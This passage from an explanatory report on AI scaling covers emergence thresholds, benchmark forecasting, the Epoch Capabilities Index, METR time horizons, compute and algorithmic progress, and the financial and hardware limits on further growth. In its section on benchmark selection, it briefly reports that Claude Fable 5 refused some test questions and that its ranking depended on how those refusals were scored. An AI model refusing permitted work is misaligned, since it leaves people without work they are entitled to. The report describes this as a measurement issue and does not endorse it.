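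On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were the exam questions in MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these four, models stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

To see whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exams with smoother measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also began to rise only below the threshold. The other measure was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to argue against emergence:

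Brier score = sum over options of (target − probability)²

averaged over questions, where the target is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, but that doesn't require any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less sure of its guesses. No model did better than 0.75 until its loss fell below the threshold.

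All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't explain every case of emergence. The evidence is limited, because the four benchmarks form two pairs of similar tests and the smoother scoring covered only the exams. The value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer. Du and colleagues warn that their results don't guarantee further thresholds at larger scales.

Once a model's loss falls below a threshold, its scores climb gradually rather than jump. A developer who tests the model regularly during training could notice the start of the climb. But the flat scores before it don't show where the threshold lies, even if the developer can forecast the loss accurately.

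### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that OpenAI made before GPT-4 finished training. One was of GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code, which wasn't in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible minimum to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, made shortly after the run began, was very accurate.

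The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the average is over problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Like the cross-entropy loss, the left side is an average negative logarithm of a probability, so it shows progress even when pass rates are very low. Suppose it starts at 2.30 and halves with each hundredfold increase in compute. On problems of equal difficulty, the pass rate then goes from 10 to 32 to 56 per cent.

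OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI presents in a chart, and almost as accurate for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The forecasts show that a developer can predict both the loss and some abilities, at least with a consistent training method. But OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. The method therefore can't predict when a model will start to solve problems that smaller models never solve, which matter most in the dispute about emergence. Outside researchers also can't repeat the calculation, because the report doesn't disclose GPT-4's compute.

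### How many tasks scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at a much wider range of tasks. They reanalysed results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks and checked whether each followed a simple curve such as

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where the loss is measured on held-out text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, did so closely. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups:

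| Kind of exception | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Non-monotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but very unevenly |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises steeply |

A well-known example of inverse scaling is Hindsight Neglect, a task that involves judging whether a bet was worth taking given the odds at the time, whatever the result. Suppose someone takes a bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $5, and wins. It was still a bad bet, because the expected loss was $89.50. Earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, but when OpenAI tested GPT-4, the trend reversed. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

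The 39 per cent figure depends on how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of another study that shared ten of the tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the other study, which used different model designs and more answer options. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the other study because its models' losses covered too narrow a range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular in another experiment, and some of the 18 regular ones might look irregular.

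### Why the training data matter

Predictions of task scores are more accurate when all the models train on the same data and researchers measure their loss on the same text. The loss is an average over many kinds of text, so two models can have the same loss and very different strengths. Suppose half the held-out text is code and half is prose. A model with a loss of 1.0 on code and 3.0 on prose averages 2.0, and so does one with 1.4 on code and 2.6 on prose, but the first probably writes better code. When models train on the same mixture, their losses on code and prose tend to fall together, so the average is a better guide to each.

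In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of data directly by training two series of models with the same architecture and data sources but different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. At equal compute, the two series got different scores on benchmarks of common sense and reasoning. Published models with the same average loss on benchmark text also differed in their scores.

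The choice of held-out text can change which training data look better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models did better when compared at the same loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better when compared at the same loss on computer code.

Ge and colleagues addressed this by giving each token in the held-out text its own weight, so that tokens relevant to a particular ability counted for more. They learned the weights from the benchmark scores of existing models and predicted the scores of others with a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The method needs only 550 text examples, but it also needs benchmark scores from many earlier models.

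Lourie and colleagues found that performance on most tasks was irregular even when the training and held-out data stayed the same.

Another approach drops the assumption of a simple curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict how a model's scores will develop from its scores in the first 20 per cent of training and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves that convert loss into scores, even though the S-curves used the true future loss. The S-curves' error was about four times as large on new model families as on familiar ones.

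Most of this improvement seems to come from the early scores. On MMLU, the error was 3.57 points for the S-curve, 2.11 for a version of the network given only scores, and 2.02 for the full version. These forecasts cover the rest of a training run that has already begun, so they don't show how well the method would predict a much larger model's scores before its training starts.

### The best attainable score for a given compute

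Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask a different question. Instead of predicting the score of a particular model, they estimate what the best post-trained models achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, placed so that 98 per cent of models at each level of compute should score below it. The data came from several thousand models with downloadable weights. At 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute of Olmo 3 32B's main run, the curves give these scores:

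| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56 |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 54 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42 |

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the curves held for newer models. They divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted a curve to each period, and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. Too many newer models scored above the curve in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. When Zhang and colleagues tested another 2,400 models, some from as late as March 2026, mathematics was again the main exception.

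They estimate that, between the beginning and end of the data, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5, but only from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Estimates for mathematics, such as the 54 per cent in the table, can therefore go out of date quickly. Because the curves include only pretraining compute, any gain from additional reinforcement learning appears as an improvement at fixed compute.

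The share of models below the curve is a lenient test, because even a line that stays flat as compute increases can have 98 per cent of models below it. Such a line missed the target share by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. On a stricter measure that also counts how far the scores are from the curve, the S-curve's error was 21 per cent lower than the flat line's. Zhang and colleagues' tests from one period to the next also stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. The results are good evidence that the curves for four benchmarks stay valid over time, but the tests didn't cover extrapolation to larger models.

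### From reliable steps to long tasks

The formula behind the sudden jumps also has a more hopeful reading. If a task takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set this equal to a chosen success rate s and solved for the number of steps:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

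| Success per step (per cent) | Steps at 50 per cent success | Steps at 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7 | 2 |
| 99 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change a model's score on a benchmark of single steps, but it would make the tasks the model can finish half the time ten times as long. When errors are rare, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. This may help explain why the length of the software tasks that models can complete has grown so fast while scores on short questions have levelled off.

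Reaching longer tasks can still take far more compute, though. Raising the accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, but it requires removing nine errors out of ten. Each doubling of the task length requires halving the error rate per step. If that rate fell as compute to the power −0.1, each halving would take 1,024 times the compute.

The calculation also assumes that the success rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave by giving them a long but very simple task. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and at every turn it looked up one word and added its number to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge, so the models could fail only in execution.

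Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant success rate of about 95.5 per cent per step would give roughly that result, but the rate fell as the task went on. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

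To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. With a perfect record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell, and this was true of larger models too. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the text already contains its earlier ones, perhaps because pretraining teaches it to continue a text in the same manner. Errors therefore aren't independent, and the formula overestimates how long a task such a model can complete.

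Models trained to reason before answering were much less affected by earlier mistakes and could carry out more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while the reasoning model R1 managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, and the next best model tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

A model can complete longer tasks if it corrects its mistakes. Suppose a programming model makes an error in 1 per cent of its steps but finds and repairs nine out of ten errors by running tests. Only 0.1 per cent of its steps then leave a lasting error, so it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of 693 steps, compared with 69 steps if it repaired nothing.

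Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a model's average success rate per step is not enough to predict how long a task it can finish. Suppose a model succeeds at 99.9 per cent of steps in half the tasks and 98 per cent in the other half. The average is 98.95 per cent, and the formula predicts that the model will complete about 4 per cent of 300-step tasks. It would actually complete about 37 per cent, nearly all of them from the easier half.

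## How fast have capabilities grown, and how much of that is due to scale?

Forecasts for single tasks often fail, but researchers can still measure overall progress using metrics that remain useful after any one test becomes too easy. The two best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and the time horizon, a metric based on task length from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both track progress over calendar time, so neither shows by itself how much of the growth came from scale.

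### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on the FrontierMath problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined easy and hard tests into one scale by assuming that

score = sigmoid( slope × (capability − difficulty) )

Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 17 per cent and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 93 per cent.

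A least-squares fit finds the parameter values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The frontier rises in a roughly straight line, and the formula does not force this result because it includes neither dates nor compute.

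For the published index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These are some of the record scores:

| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
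| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year after that. It warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, which weakens the comparison. A later Epoch AI analysis estimates growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, but only 6 a year for models not trained to reason.

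A trend line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 reaches about 165 in September 2026 and 168 in November, so Astra was close to the trend and Fable 5.2 was about six points above it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also place Fable 5.2 above the trend. One record is not enough to establish a new rate, and scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the model. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has 153.1 in one Epoch AI table and 154.0 in another. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

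A single number for overall capability also doesn't show which tasks a model is especially good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images.

A deeper problem is that one point may not mean the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal units in this sense, and that claims about exponential growth or a slowdown require them. The ECI shows how the apparent shape of growth depends on the measure. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), so a straight line on their scale corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks. Their frontier trend of 0.55 units a year on the original scale corresponds to a time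 horizon that grows about 7.6-fold each year.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that falls as the tasks get longer:

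success rate = sigmoid( k × log₂( horizon / task length ) )

where k determines how sharply success falls with each doubling in length.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 initially had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If success follows a logistic curve, these figures imply that the log-odds of success fall by about 0.41 each time task length doubles. The model should then complete about 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

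If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one, or 93 minutes. It is actually 27 minutes, so some short tasks must be hard for the model for reasons other than their length. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can complete every five-hour task.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added longer tasks and gave these growth rates:

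| Period | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 17-fold |

The periods overlap, and the estimate for the most recent one is based on the fewest models. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, or about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The correction mainly affected the newest models, so it also makes the recent trend somewhat less steep.

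Measurement noise matters more at the top of the range. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR warned that measurements at this level are noisy, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

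Long time horizons are hard to measure because there are few long tasks. Suppose the estimate depends on ten tasks of about 16 hours each, and the model completes five. One more success would raise the rate from 50 to 60 per cent. With a k of 0.41, that is equivalent to doubling the horizon. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, the 50 per cent point lies beyond the data and depends on the assumed shape of the curve. New long tasks are expensive because METR must find experts and pay them for days of work on each. In the title of their November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR described capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

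### How a benchmark fills up

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the two scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. The higher one came from a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the rise from March to July. Only the standard score is comparable with the earlier ones,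 but the higher score may be closer to what a customer with good software can get from the model.

The S-curve in the ECI explains why benchmarks saturate so quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, where Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 per cent. The two models are 12.5 points apart on the ECI, which is less than a year of growth at the frontier. If most of a benchmark's questions are similarly difficult, steadily improving models go from solving few of them to solving nearly all of them in a short time, so a jump like this is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

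### Growth in training compute

One possible cause of capability growth is the increase in training compute, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Compute for the largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only if those runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer.

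Comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained at the same time gives a rough estimate of how much compute alone raises ECI scores. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter model took ten times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model scores 113.6 in Epoch AI's table and the smaller one 98.4, a difference of about 15 points. The first LLaMA generation gives about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. A fivefold increase is about 70 per cent of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so fivefold annual growth in compute would by itself add between 8 and 11 points a year, out of the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI observes.

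This probably overstates the contribution of scale. Frontier models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year, even though they also benefited from better methods and data. Either their compute grew by less than a factor of five, or a tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points near the frontier than it did for Llama 2. The scores of these older models are also uncertain by about 7 points in either direction.

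The share of progress due to scale also differs between abilities. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained models with the best post-trained models for the same pretraining compute. The pretrained models scored nearly as well on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far worse on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. Pretraining scale therefore accounts for much more of the progress on tests of knowledge than on tests of reasoning.

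### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Better methods and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute. A report by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, gives an early example. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of its programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 per cent, and a billion-dollar version would have reached about 80 per cent. The record was already higher because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

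Estimates of how fast the compute required to reach a given level of performance falls vary widely. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on models' losses on held-out text, is about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues use capability scores instead and estimate about sixfold, which they consider higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. For models catching up to a level that frontier models have already reached, estimates range from 16-fold to 60-fold.

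Part of the disagreement is about which performance measure to hold constant. Training on selected questions, answers and worked solutions can raise benchmark scores a lot with little effect on the loss on ordinary text. Olmo 3's large gain in mathematics from mid-training is an example. Such gains count as algorithmic progress in estimates based on scores but are mostly missing from estimates based on loss.

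Matching an existing model is also easier than advancing the frontier. A developer who follows a year later can copy published methods and train a small model on a larger one's answers. The efficiency calculation leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so the follower looks very efficient. High estimates may therefore correctly measure how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls, yet be a poor guide to how quickly the best models improve.

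Parameter counts can exaggerate the gain in efficiency further. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, released nine months after Llama 2, scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, so the two took nearly the same compute to train.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed target on standard hardware, gives a cleaner measurement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes after 82 improvements. That is a 33-fold gain in roughly two years, or between five- and sixfold a year. Because the target and hardware stayed the same, the comparison doesn't rely on estimates of compute. But the contest uses one small model, and a technique that saves time there may not help a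 model ten thousand times larger.

### Do better methods depend on scale?

Some improvements multiply efficiency by the same factor at every model size. Hestness and colleagues found this in recurrent networks, where better designs lowered the loss curve without making it steeper. Other improvements help more as models grow, and the corrected Chinchilla formula gives an example.

Gopher took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. By the formula, a model with the best split between parameters and data would have reached the same loss with half as much compute. If DeepMind had used a hundred times as much compute and followed Kaplan's advice to put most of the increase into parameters, the best split would have reached the resulting loss with about a seventh of the compute. The same discovery therefore saves a larger share of the compute at the larger scale.

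In such cases, the annual rate of algorithmic progress depends on how fast compute grows. If compute had stopped growing, the better split would have saved much less. Researchers also need compute to find and test improvements, so slower hardware growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine the two rates into effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some earlier year. With fivefold growth in training compute and threefold algorithmic progress, it grows by

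5 × 3 = 15 times a year

and with sixfold algorithmic progress, by 30 times a year. After three years the totals are 3,375 and 27,000, compared with 125 for training compute alone. A disagreement about methods by a factor of 2 has grown to a factor of 8.

The Llama comparison, at 12 to 15 ECI points per tenfold increase, provides a rough check. At that rate, 15-fold annual growth should add 14 to 18 points a year, and 30-fold growth 18 to 22. The observed gain fits only the bottom of the lower range. This again suggests that a tenfold increase adds fewer points at the frontier, since a smaller gain per tenfold increase would be consistent with either growth rate.

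Multiplying the rates assumes that they are independent, which the Gopher example contradicts. It also treats every improvement as a substitute for more hardware. Reasoning training fits this poorly because it changes how much a model gains from test-time compute. A model that gives short direct answers might need an impractical amount of pretraining to match one that reasons for thousands of tokens, or it might never match it. In terms of effective compute, the first case would be an enormous efficiency gain and the second would have no value. Effective compute also leaves out the extra compute used to generate longer answers.

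Loss would measure improvements in pretraining more directly, but developers have rarely published it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI disclosed how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, just over five months later. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, yet it scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. At the frontier's average pace, that 12.4-point gain would have taken nearly eleven months.

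GPT-4.5 answers without extended reasoning and is the last model to set a record on Epoch AI's trend for such models. GPT-5 was trained to reason and spends more compute on its answers. A plot of ability against training compute would go backwards, toward less compute, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, because the models come from different recipes, each with its own curve. Neither release contradicts the scaling laws, which describe one recipe at different sizes.

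DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a closer comparison because they share the same pretrained base. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, so post-training and longer answers added 6.6 points, or nearly six months of growth at the frontier, without a larger pretraining run.

### AI's contribution to its own development

Since late 2025, the use of AI in research and development may have become another important cause of capability growth. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. With much less confidence, it attributed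 about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

If that is right, recent progress depends less directly on larger training runs than earlier progress did. But outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also notes that the index it relied on may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

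The evidence from released models is more ambiguous. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone looking only at these models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that nobody outside the company can test.

### Selected and contaminated benchmarks

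Developers choose which results to publish when they release a model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra as somewhat selected to make the model look good. Independent indices reduce this problem, but their rankings also depend on choices about scoring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused some test questions and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators accepted those answers, and dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures. Neither rule is obviously wrong, since the first measures the product that customers use and the second measures the model itself.

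Test questions can leak into training data, and this contamination is hard to detect. The Olmo 3 team found whole benchmarks in public datasets. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in frontier models' scores on AIME 2025 and found no clear evidence, though they checked only that test. Contamination also can't easily explain progress on new problems, or on tests whose questions the organisers keep private. A more likely distortion is that developers train on material resembling the benchmarks, which raises scores legitimately but makes the tests less representative of other work.

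### Test scores and useful work

The strongest doubts concern what the tests leave out. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed too few people, that the sample was biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR had already acknowledged much of the point about realism. A program can score every task, the model doesn't have to work with anyone else, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks have severe penalties for mistakes.

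Data from inside OpenAI show how much this can matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours that spring. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The models and methods differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The agents' success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

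Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate both current ability and its growth. His claim about current ability is well supported, but his claim about growth depends on his use of an 80 per cent success rate.

Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's figures, with 3 and 6 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That horizon doubled roughly every five months, close to METR's own trend. On the same curves, the 80 per cent horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 17. Each curve is a rough extrapolation from two points, and OpenAI produced the underlying estimates itself. Still, the results suggest that agents became able to do much longer tasks some of the time while remaining unreliable on short ones. The unreliability may matter more to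 a company that has to check every result.

People who use the systems can overestimate the benefit. Infobae reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. It estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about 2.

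METR has also tested models on open-ended research, scoring them by the size of the improvement they make. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the NanoGPT training run, which volunteers had already optimised heavily. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of work on each 1 per cent, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. The newer models could thus make real progress on a problem without a known answer, but people still did so more cheaply at this budget.

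## Can the growth continue, and what do forecasters expect?

Frontier models have improved partly because developers have increased training compute about fivefold each year. How long that growth can continue depends on the supply of money, chips, power and text, and on whether better methods, some of them now found by AI, can make up for a shortage.

### The arithmetic of diminishing returns

If a model's loss is proportional to compute to the power −k, halving the loss takes 2^(1/k) times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured a k of 0.05 for the whole loss, so halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. For the reducible part of the loss alone, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a k of about 0.178, so halving that part takes about 49 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, a million-fold increase takes 8.6 years and a 49-fold increase takes 2.4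 years.

Each further halving multiplies the required compute by the same factor, so at the better exponent two halvings take 2,401 times the compute and three take about 118,000 times. If a developer instead added a fixed amount of compute each year, equal to the starting amount, the first halving would take 48 years and the second another 2,352. Steady proportional progress therefore requires exponentially growing inputs, unless methods improve.

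Useful ability can grow quickly even when a model's loss falls slowly. Halving a model's error rate per step can double the length of the tasks it completes, and customers pay for completed tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope equivalent to 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each tenfold increase in compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds that the leading AI developer's revenue has also risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Together, these figures suggest that revenue has grown about as fast as effective compute, although a tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss. Revenue is a rough measure of usefulness, since it also depends on prices and on how much computing capacity a company sets aside for customers.

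### Money, chips and power

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year.

Google, Meta and Amazon can no longer pay for all of their investment out of current income. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the three companies together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later. Microsoft still had a surplus. Investors have noticed the change. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in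 a day after its results.

The companies still plan to spend more. Alphabet's finance chief expects a significant increase in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. If the bank counts the same four companies, that is about 60 per cent above this year's plans. Growth of 84 per cent a year would be much harder to sustain, because it would take annual spending past $8 trillion by 2030, more than a quarter of what the US economy now produces.

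If spending rose 60 per cent in a year and chips delivered 40 per cent more computation per dollar, the computing capacity bought that year would grow about 2.2-fold, well short of the fivefold growth in compute used by the largest training runs.

AI companies also can't always get computing capacity on time, even when they have the money. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and the industry was still short of advanced chips and data-centre power in October. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, Epoch AI named power and chip production as the tightest limits. Chip production depends on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors, and on the advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times its estimate for Grok 4, would probably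 be feasible by 2030. If training compute kept growing at its past rate of fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach this limit in early 2029.

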